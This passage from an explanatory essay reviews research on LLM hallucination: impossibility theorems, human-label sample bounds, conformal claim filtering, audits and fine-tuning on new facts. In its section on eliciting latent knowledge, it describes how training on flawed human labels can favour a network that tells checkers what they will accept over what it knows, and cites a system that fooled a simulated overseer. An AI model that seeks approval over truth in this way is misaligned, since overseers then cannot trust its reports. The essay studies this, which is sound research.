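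The theorem is also a weak guide to errors about real facts. The proof constructs f to contradict the models' answers, but Kalai's birthday doesn't depend on what a chatbot answers. Any finite list of facts, even the birthdays of all 8 billion people alive, would fit in a table that a program can search, so the theorem can't rule out a model that gets all of them right.

Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. Their more concrete examples are calculations, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. There are more than a million such strings of length 20, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so a model with limited time must fail once the strings are long enough. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that their theorem for individual models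 doesn't apply when a model can consult outside sources such as a database.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, noticed that journalists and an online encyclopedia were citing such proofs as evidence of a fundamental limit. They accept the mathematics but ask how often users would encounter the errors. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. The chance that a user asks any question after the twentieth is then less than one in a million. A model that got all of those later questions wrong would make infinitely many errors, but almost no users would see one.

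Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are, given enough correct examples drawn from the same mix of questions that users ask. Their proof uses a method called the Rote Memorizer, which is LeCun's giant lookup table. It stores every example question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. This works because the number of short questions is finite and very long ones are rare, so with enough examples the table covers nearly everything people ask.

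The number of examples required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" has 37 characters. Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10^54 examples to cover questions of that length, even with an alphabet of only 26 letters and a space. By comparison, LeCun's figure for the pretraining text was about 10^13 tokens. They acknowledge that the number of examples can be huge, and show that no other method could need far fewer without assuming something about the structure of language.

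The reply to Xu and colleagues succeeds because it shows that infinitely many errors need not matter in practice. But it offers little support to Sutskever's hope that models can learn from a modest amount of feedback, since the low error rate comes from almost complete coverage. A smaller checked sample could be enough only if the questions or the model's behaviour follow patterns, which the proof deliberately doesn't assume.

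The examples must also be correct, although Suzuki and colleagues note that their reasoning essentially holds if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. Occasional mistakes by trainers would then do little harm, but false statements that most trainers overlook, as in Hosking and colleagues' study, would still be harmful.

### Breadth and validity

A model can also avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of safe statements. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a learner that sees only valid examples and has to write new ones. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, each a possible set of all valid statements, and an opponent reveals statements from the true one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any such list some learner will, after a finite number of examples, write only valid new statements. *Characterizing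 Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that their learner does this by restricting itself to smaller and smaller sets of statements, so it may end up using very little of the language.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a learner could avoid that loss. They say a model has breadth if it can write every valid statement it hasn't seen. They proved that for most of the interesting lists of candidates, no model that writes token by token can have breadth without producing invalid statements.

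For example, suppose that either all whole numbers are valid, including negative ones, or only those above some unknown limit, and that the lowest example so far is −40. A learner that writes only numbers above −40 will make no errors but may leave out infinitely many valid numbers, while one that writes −41 may be wrong. Further examples can never settle whether a limit exists, because it could always lie just below the lowest number seen.

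*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) finds a conflict between avoiding errors and achieving breadth under every formal definition of breadth that earlier papers had considered. Full breadth is a demanding standard, however, and more recent papers measure what share of the language a model covers. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Wei have designed a learner that eventually stops making errors but still covers a substantial share. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers models that keep making errors at a fixed rate, and shows that for some lists of languages a higher error rate doesn't increase breadth.

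These conflicts arise when a model learns from valid text alone. Trainers can also supply negative examples, which are statements marked as false. If a trainer marks −50 as invalid, the learner knows that a limit exists and that it is no lower than −50. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both valid and invalid examples, a learner can reach full breadth without errors for any countable collection of candidate languages. They present this as theoretical evidence for the value of human feedback.

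The guarantee assumes that every label is correct and that the learner can have as many as it needs. The chance of failure falls exponentially as labels accumulate, but the rate depends on the language and on which examples turn up, so the theorem gives no number of checks that would be enough. In the example with whole numbers, one negative label rules out infinitely many candidates because the candidates follow a pattern. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a label that rejects 15 June for Kalai still leaves 364 possible dates.

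## What a sample of human labels can guarantee

Mathematicians can calculate how many checks are enough if the learner chooses from a finite list of possibilities and the checked cases are a random sample of the cases it will face later. That number depends on the length of the list, not on how many questions people might ask. The calculation assumes, for now, that every label is correct.

### Rules and lookup tables

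Suppose developers want a rule for when a model should answer and when it should abstain. They draw up a list H of |H| candidate rules, pick m cases at random, and have people label the right behaviour in each. They then keep a rule that agrees with every label. The rule will err on at most a share ε of all cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. The proof is short:

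1. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a share ε of cases. It agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m labels with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. The list contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with every label is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Requiring this chance to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

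For a million candidate rules, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the logarithms are 13.8 and 3.0. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives about 1,700 labels, which would cost about $200 at Min and colleagues' price of 11 to 12 cents per claim. A billion candidate rules would need only about 2,400 labels.

Now suppose the model has to learn a million independent yes/no facts, each as likely to be true as false. Every way of filling in the table of answers is a candidate, so |H| is 2^1,000,000 and the formula asks for 69 million labels. Checking every fact once would be far cheaper, but there is no real shortcut. A label for one fact gives no information about the others, so the model gets half of the unchecked facts wrong on average. Its expected error is half the share left uncovered:

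| Facts checked, out of a million | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 1,700 | 49.9% |
| 500,000 | 25% |
| 980,000 | 1% |

A sample can therefore teach a rule but not arbitrary facts. The 1,700 labels that would be enough to learn when to answer would fill in very little of the table of facts.

The calculation for rules also assumes that the list contains a good rule, which it won't if nothing inside a model distinguishes memorised dates from invented ones. If the best rule is decent but imperfect, developers have to estimate error rates instead of eliminating rules. Estimating the error rates of all million rules to within one percentage point takes about 88,000 labels.

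Fine-tuning a whole network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters means choosing among 2^(112 billion) possible settings, so the formula requires nearly 8 trillion labels. Networks often generalise from far fewer, but the formula doesn't explain why and therefore can't guarantee that a fine-tuned network will abstain when it should. It is most useful when developers leave the network unchanged and use the labels to choose something simple, such as a confidence cut-off.

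### What false examples add

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn to tell if a model ever hallucinates. Their detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. After each true statement, it guesses whether everything the model can produce is true. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses. As in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, the set of all true statements is one of a list of candidate languages.

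With true examples alone, Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible only for collections in which the detector could work out the true language itself. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that very few collections allow this. In the earlier example, where either all whole numbers are valid or only those above some unknown limit, an opponent can keep the detector guessing forever about a model that can write any whole number:

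1. The opponent shows lower and lower numbers until the detector decides that the model makes no errors. It must decide this eventually, or it will be wrong if every number is valid.
2. With −40 as the lowest number so far, the opponent now shows only numbers from −40 upwards. The detector must eventually change its mind, or it will be wrong if the valid numbers start at −40.
3. The opponent shows −41 and starts again.

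(Karbasi and colleagues' own example, in which the valid numbers are the multiples of some unknown number, is a slip. That number is itself one of the examples, so the detector only has to take the smallest number it has seen.)

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. The detector checks whether the model can produce each statement labelled false, and reports a hallucination at the first match. If the model can produce any falsehood, that falsehood will eventually appear among the labelled statements.

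Karbasi and colleagues present this theorem as theoretical support for RLHF, but the proof assumes a labelled list of every possible statement. The detector learns no pattern from the labels. For the birthdays of 8 billion people, the list would have about 2.9 trillion entries, and a model whose only error was the last entry would pass every check before that one. The theorem shows that false examples carry information that true ones lack, but not that a small sample is enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

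An earlier paper, *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), does limit the number of checks. The learner has some valid text and a list of candidate models, and can send any statement to a checker, who may be a person. The aim is to find a model that fits the text about as well as the best error-free candidate and almost never writes anything invalid.

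A learner that must choose a model from the list may need a very large number of checks. Suppose the text contains only the number 0, and each candidate writes 0 half the time and a number unique to it the other half. The checker accepts only 0 and one other number, which the learner doesn't know. The learner may have to check nearly every number to find the candidate that makes no errors. A model that always writes 0 would fit the text perfectly and make no errors, but it isn't on the list.

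Hanneke and colleagues therefore let the learner build a model of its own:

1. The learner picks the candidate that fits the text best among those that cannot write anything the checker has rejected.
2. It has this candidate write a batch of statements and sends them to the checker.
3. If the checker rejects none, the learner keeps the candidate. Otherwise it records the rejected statements and returns to step 1.
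4. If no candidate has passed after a set number of rounds, the learner picks one of the earlier candidates at random. It lets this candidate write a statement only if some later candidate could also have written it, and otherwise substitutes a statement known to be valid.

The filter in step 4 works because later candidates cannot write anything the checker has already rejected. If an earlier candidate often wrote falsehoods that a later candidate could also write, the earlier one's batch would probably have included one of those falsehoods, which would have ruled out the later candidate. The safe substitute serves the same purpose as "I don't know".

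The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as in the sample bound. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) shows that fewer checks can be enough if the models that fit the text well already produce valid outputs a reasonable share of the time. But even when the questions can be chosen, a few checks are not enough to learn birthdays. With one candidate for every way of assigning birthdays to N people, the logarithm is about 5.9 × N, so the guarantee again needs checks in proportion to the number of people.

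### Deleting doubtful claims

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and delete the claims it is least sure of. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use human labels to decide how many claims to delete. The name comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for controlling how often a model's output is wrong. In outline, the method works like this:

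1. The model answers n sample questions, and a program splits the answers into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. One way to compute it is to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers contain the claim.
3. People label every claim. For each answer, the developers note the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
4. They sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate they will tolerate. This score is the cut-off.
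5. From every new answer, the program deletes all claims that score at or below the cut-off.

If a new question comes from the same mix as the sample, the remaining part of its answer contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose people have checked nine answers, and the highest-scoring false claim in each scored 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.88. With α at 20%, the cut-off is the eighth score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.62. A new answer about Kalai contains the claims that he is a computer scientist (0.97), that he has worked at Microsoft Research (0.80) and that his birthday is 15 June (0.20). A low score for the date is realistic, since DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time. The program deletes the birthday and keeps the other two claims.

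The guarantee holds because the new answer comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, so its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any rank among the ten, from first (lowest) to tenth. The filter fails only if that claim ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time. A 90% guarantee would raise the cut-off to 0.88, and the program would also delete the true claim about Microsoft. A 95% guarantee would require a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the program would have to delete everything.

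Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowdworkers' labels from earlier studies. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the program removed his date and place of birth and three supposed award nominations, but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

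At Min and colleagues' price, checking 50 biographies costs $200. So few are enough because the labels only have to set one number.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random numbers, but the program then has to delete nearly everything. How much it can keep depends on how well confidence tracks truth. Later tests were less encouraging. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions at a 90% guarantee and kept 24% of the claims, or 39% with an improved score. The filter removed almost all of an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, but left it nearly intact when they lowered the guarantee to 63%.

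*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) found that, with smaller models and an 80% guarantee, the filter deleted over 80% of the true claims. Because an empty answer counts as free of errors, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted empty answers separately. It found that strict guarantees often left nothing useful, even when the model had a reference text containing the answer.

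The guarantee is also an average over all questions. When Rubashevskii and colleagues applied one cut-off to eight subjects with a target of 80% error-free answers, they got 88% for films but 65% for artworks. Cherian and colleagues found that the guarantee was less reliable for biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages get few visits. Both groups reduced these differences by varying the cut-off with the question. In Cherian and colleagues' biographies, this meant deleting more claims about obscure people, which does not improve the model's knowledge of them.

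### Auditing a finished model

When people check a random sample of a finished model's answers, they test only one model, so |H| is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the sample bound shrinks to ln(1/δ)/ε. Hanneke and colleagues use a bound of this form to test whether a candidate is valid enough. For 95% confidence, people need to check about 3/ε answers. If they check 3,000 answers and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.1%.

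An audit of a sample can show that errors are rare, but it can't rule them out. A chatbot with an error rate of 0.1% could still give a million wrong answers out of a billion. To be confident that the rate is below one in a billion, people would need to check about 3 billion answers without finding an error, which is more than the chatbot gave.

The 3,000 checks are enough whether the chatbot gives a million answers or a trillion, so the size of the long tail doesn't prevent an audit. But the overall error rate can be low even when the rate on one subject is high. If only 30 of the 3,000 answers concern obscure people, finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for such people is probably below about 10%. Auditors can sample more heavily from the subjects they worry about. They would need about 3,000 more checks on obscure people to lower that limit to 0.1% as well.

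### When the questions or the model change

All these guarantees require new questions to come from the same mix as the checked ones. Suppose a model errs on 0.05% of questions about well-known people and 20% of questions about obscure ones. If one question in a thousand is about an obscure person, the overall error rate is 0.07%. If a genealogy site adopts the model and that share rises to one in ten, the same model's error rate becomes about 2%, nearly 30 times higher.

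In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They used conformal prediction to give each question a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, setting the cut-off for including an option on one subject and testing it on another. All 16 models fell well below 90% on some pairs of subjects, and several did so on more than half. It helped to give more weight to the checked questions that most resembled the new subject. This requires a batch of new questions but no new labels, so developers can do it as soon as they see what users are asking. But it relies on the model's confidence behaving similarly on similar questions, which nobody can confirm without checking some of the new answers.

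The guarantee can also fail when the model changes. Chen and colleagues set cut-offs using labelled claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from smaller models. The share of error-free answers often fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible falsehoods, and the share dropped sharply. Adding the same proportion of falsehoods to the labelled sample restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. Developers would also have to know that proportion in advance.

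RLHF changes the model, so the answers people labeled before training are no longer a random sample of what it writes afterwards. Developers who want a guarantee for the finished model need to check a new random sample of its answers.

### When the labels are wrong

So far every label has been correct. Random mistakes do limited damage, because they cancel out when several people check the same statement. Systematic errors, which people make in the same direction, don't cancel out. The table compares three cases in which the majority decides:

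| People checking each statement | Majority wrong if each person slips independently 20% of the time | Majority wrong if everyone is mistaken about the same 20% of statements | Majority accepts a falsehood that each person has a 65% chance of believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 72% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 20% | 85% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 20% | 92% |

In the last column, adding checkers makes the results worse. The 65% is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted after RLHF in Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that all the wrong answers are equally convincing. Even if only one person rates each answer, a reward model combines ratings in a similar way, because it learns what people tend to prefer across many similar answers. This averages out individual raters' slips but doesn't remove a preference for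 confident answers that the raters share.

An audit is also weaker when auditors systematically miss errors. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers reported only about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. If auditors catch one error in five and report none in 3,000 answers, the true error rate could be as high as 0.5%. If they never notice a certain type of error, no number of checks can put an upper limit on its rate.

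Developers can estimate how much their checkers miss by planting errors. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about research he had worked on at OpenAI, Leike (2024) describes inserting a flaw into a model's answer. The altered answer is very probably worse than the original, even if nobody knows how good the original was. If checkers catch 40 of 200 planted errors, developers can multiply the number of reported errors by about five to estimate the true number. Leike warns that it is hard to make planted flaws look natural. If they are easier to spot than the model's own mistakes, the corrected error rate will still be too low.

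Another option Leike describes is to pay more knowledgeable people to relabel part of the sample. An archivist with an hour can correct a birthday that a crowdworker had three minutes to check. Relabeling is less suited to the tasks Leike was mainly concerned with, where he expects developers to run out of people who know more than the model.

### Learning what checkers would accept

If checkers share a mistake, the sample bound still holds, but it applies to predicting their labels rather than the truth. A rule that agrees with 1,700 random labels will predict about 99% of the labels that the same checkers would give, whether or not those labels are true.

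Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the resulting problem the name "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. A model may know that a statement is false, but training on human judgements may not bring that knowledge out. Suppose a network could learn either to state what its own knowledge supports or to state what a checker would accept. The case for expecting the second outcome runs as follows:

1. Wherever the checkers are right and the network knows the answer, honesty and approval-seeking produce the same answers, so the labels can't distinguish them.
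2. Wherever the checkers are wrong, approval-seeking fits the labels better. If they share a mistake on 2% of 1,700 cases, an honest network contradicts 34 labels and an approval-seeking one contradicts none.
3. Training favours whatever fits the labels, so more labels of the same kind make approval-seeking more likely.

Removing the 34 mistaken labels would leave the two tied, and the network could still seek approval on questions outside the sample. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which a simulated overseer could not see whether an AI system had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the system learned to approach the ghost.

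Even if an honest network and an approval-seeking one fit the labels equally well, training may not be equally likely to produce them. An approval-seeking network has to predict what a checker knows and will bother to look up, while an honest one needs only its own knowledge. Training may favour whichever is easier to learn, and the labels alone can't show which that is.

For facts such as birthdays, developers can test whether a network gives true answers or only answers that trainers approve. They can ask about people whose birth records exist but whom a hurried trainer wouldn't look up, and then check the answers against the records. If they also train on labels from people who did consult the records, approval and truth coincide on those cases. A network could still learn to be accurate about people with records and to invent dates for everyone else. Checkers can discourage this by rejecting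 every claim for which they find no source, though they will sometimes reject a true one.

OpenAI tested the more general question of whether a model can outgrow its teacher's mistakes, in experiments published in 2023. Leike describes the method, known as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model stands in for the human trainer:

1. The researchers train the small model on half of the data, with correct labels.
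2. The small model labels the other half and makes mistakes.
3. A larger model trains on those flawed labels.
4. The researchers compare it with the small model, and with a large model trained on correct labels.

If the larger model had only learned to predict its teacher's labels, it would have been no more accurate than the teacher. It was more accurate on a range of language tasks, even when its pretraining had used about 10,000 times as much computing power as the teacher's, though it did not match a large model trained on correct labels. So flawed labels can bring out knowledge that the labeller lacks, which gives some support to Sutskever's view that pretrained models mainly need people to teach them how to behave.

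The results were much worse for reward modelling, the task of judging which of two answers is better, where the larger model hardly outperformed its teacher. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models that know more than their trainers, because the reward model is the part of RLHF that learns from human judgements. He added that this was reasoning by analogy, since people differ from small models.

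The analogy is especially imperfect for unchecked facts, because a trainer who looks up Kalai's birthday is no longer a weak teacher. Nothing in OpenAI's experiments would have led the small models to favour confident-sounding answers, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did favour them. A larger model may disregard a small model's scattered mistakes more easily than a preference present in all its trainers' ratings.

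## Experiments that teach models new facts

A trainer who has looked up Kalai's birthday can give the model the correct date as an example to imitate. If trainers did this for enough people, coverage would rise. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman of OpenAI argued that such examples can make a model less truthful even when all of them are correct.

### The Han Solo example

According to The Decoder's report of the talk, Schulman described a pretrained network as a store of facts and fine-tuning as learning a procedure for reading them out. Suppose a trainer writes that the genre of *Star Wars* is science fiction. The model already has that fact from pretraining, so it only learns to report it. Now suppose the trainer is asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and correctly writes "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model learns to produce a title even when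 it has none stored. The trainer cannot see which facts the model has stored.

Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may either memorise the answer, which does no harm but helps with only one question, or generalise from the example and learn to make things up.

One reader objected under Goldberg's post that InstructGPT made up information less often after supervised fine-tuning than before, though the figures for this don't cover answers from memory. Another argued that since developers usually adjust the whole network, fine-tuning should add the missing fact to the model's stored knowledge just as pretraining would, but only experiments could settle whether it does.

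### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an early controlled test on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model questions about real places, people and works, repeating each question 170 times across ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and sorted the other facts by how reliably the model got them right. About 36% of the facts were unknown. One was the location of a place called Benedict, which is in Hubbard County. The model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

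They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were in none of the sets. The model learned the unknown facts slowly. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce all of them. The table shows the test accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts:

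| How the original model did on the test question | At the best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer right with every prompt | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Top answer right with some prompts | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Right only in some random samples | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Never right | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| All questions | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The first row covers questions the original model had answered reliably. After learning unrelated new facts, the model got nearly half of them wrong. A model trained for 50 passes on well-known facts still answered 98.4% of such questions correctly, so long training alone does not explain the drop. The "never right" row shows that learning one new fact helps little with another, as the theory of arbitrary facts predicts.

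Across all the training sets, a simple formula described the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The harm also spread to other types of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

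Gekhman and colleagues could avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or by removing the unknown facts from the training set. Neither method raises coverage, because the model doesn't learn the new facts. They also tried replacing the answers to questions about unknown facts with "I don't know". When half the training facts were unknown to the model, this cut wrong answers from 57% of all test questions to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

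Training on facts that the model had got right with some prompts but not others gave the highest accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. This fits Sutskever's view of what trainers contribute. The study tested one model, and only on short answers.

### What a model does when it has to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how models answer questions outside their knowledge. They reasoned that a model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training examples can still reduce its average penalty by learning one general-purpose guess for all of them. It should then make the same guess when a user asks something unfamiliar.

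In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards that same split, whatever the right answer was. When the training answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's guesses were also spread evenly.

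With trivia questions, the researchers could train a model to answer unfamiliar ones with "I don't know" instead of a guess. The model then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The labels therefore have to match what the model knows, which Schulman's trainers can't see. Developers can estimate it by questioning the model repeatedly, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

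Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options lost 1.75 points on average. The model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points, but increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored 0.

The experiments on reward models bear most directly on coverage. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, and checked the claims with an automatic version of Min and colleagues' method. Some of those claims were true but unfamiliar to Llama 2, and the reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims far too high. They trained another on texts written by Llama 2. Since Llama 2's claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, this reward model learned to score such claims low. Reinforcement learning with it produced far fewer false claims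 and about as many true ones. Adding correctly checked facts to the ratings can therefore make a reward model worse if those facts are unfamiliar to the model.

### False confidence before any fine-tuning

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that confident guesses can also arise in a model without any input from human trainers. The researchers pretrained a small network, with 44 million parameters, on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a date of birth, and none could be worked out from the others.

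If a hundred birthplaces are equally common, a model that has no information about a person should give each a probability of 1%. Early in training, the network did roughly this for everyone. Once it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who weren't in its training data, and did worse on them than a model that used only how common each attribute was. But it was less confident about these people than about those in its training data, so its confidence was still some indication of what it had learned.

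Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on new people. Within a few hundred steps it had lost much of its knowledge of the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced how much it had lost by the end but didn't prevent the early collapse. Extra training on people who had rarely appeared in the original data raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without a collapse. Fine-tuning seems to be safer when it reinforces weakly learned facts than when it introduces new people.

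Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the harm from new facts also depends on how they are grouped. They used facts about invented people's birth years, death years, universities and subjects of study, and worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When every training example of one type, such as universities, was new to the model, its accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even for people it already knew. The same number of new facts did less harm when the model also trained on known facts of that type. Trainers would therefore create the most harmful case by writing a batch of answers on a subject the model knew nothing about.

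Training on known facts at the end undid much of the damage. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Dang and colleagues confirmed their main findings on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Forgetting and how to reduce it

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other facts it had known well. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this drop as forgetting, in which new facts overwrite old ones.

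Their remedy is called self-distillation:

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the format, and save a copy.
2. Continue training on the known and new facts together.
3. At each step, add a penalty for how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's.

The table compares it with other ways of training:

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts not in the training set |
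|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None in the training set | 95.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Adjusting only the attention layers, which pass information between words | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation recovered about 13 of the 15 points of accuracy lost since the peak. Compared with training on known facts alone, the loss was 18 points, and self-distillation recovered 72% of it. By the same comparison, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and self-distillation recovered about 80% of that loss. Methods that limited changes to the model's parameters instead of its output left accuracy on old facts at 83% or lower in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

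The researchers also used Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers that resembles real training data more closely. Accuracy on known facts peaked at 86.9% and ended at 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, while it ended at 85.2% with self-distillation. However, the final accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning was only 2.6 points lower than before any fine-tuning, a loss of about 6 of the 229 test questions. Fine-tuning on everyday data may therefore do much less harm than fine-tuning on data where half of the examples are new facts.

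To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model was taught a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the identifiers. In a test with 10,000 facts and four degrees of resemblance to real names, the loss grew with the resemblance, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

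They explain this by treating the network as a memory in which each name is a list of numbers, called a vector. Learning a new fact changes the score of an old answer by roughly:

learning rate × effect of the new answer × overlap between the two names' vectors

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. The account predicts which names do more harm, but not how much more. If it also holds for people's names, teaching a model new birthdays would be one of the more harmful cases, since most people share parts of their names with many others.

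Kaplan and colleagues argue that if the model were simply learning to answer without knowing, as Schulman proposes, the form of the name shouldn't matter, yet random identifiers were harmless. This result counts against the idea that a habit of guessing damages facts the model already knows. But they define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, so they didn't test whether it invents more about people it has never heard of. Kang and colleagues did test unfamiliar questions, and their results fit Schulman's account. Fine-tuning on new facts can apparently make a model both forget facts it knew and invent ones it doesn't know, and self-distillation has been shown to reduce only the forgetting.

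### The price of raising coverage

The models did eventually learn the missing facts through fine-tuning, but learning to repeat an answer is easier than learning to use it. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested this with commercial services for fine-tuning models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The services averaged only 19% accuracy on questions that required the models to apply updated knowledge, such as a revised medical guideline, in a new form.

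Developers get better results by restating each fact in many ways. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) turned 6 million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens of varied text, about 170,000 per article. Even large amounts of text may teach a model little about obscure subjects. In *AFCS* (2026), another 20 billion tokens of fact-based text raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SimpleQA from 5.9% to 9.1%. The $4 million estimate for checking biographies of a million people doesn't include this extra writing and training.

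Most of the evidence of harm comes from small models and isolated facts, so it doesn't show how much a leading model would forget, or whether well-mixed training data would prevent the forgetting. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from longer answers. It found that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote more accurate biographies when its training answers contained only claims it already knew, though the model also declined more requests.

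Better methods could make it safe to teach a model a million birthdays, which would let it answer a million more questions correctly. But if every training example gave a date, Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the model would also give dates for people whose birthdays it had never learned.

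## Experiments that teach models when to answer

Kang and colleagues taught models to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions. Other experiments have tested how far this behavior carries over to questions about people and subjects outside the training set.

### A scoring rule for abstention

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on tests that give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score. They propose that a test should state a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1, and mark as follows:

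- A correct answer earns 1 point.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- An error loses t/(1 − t) points.

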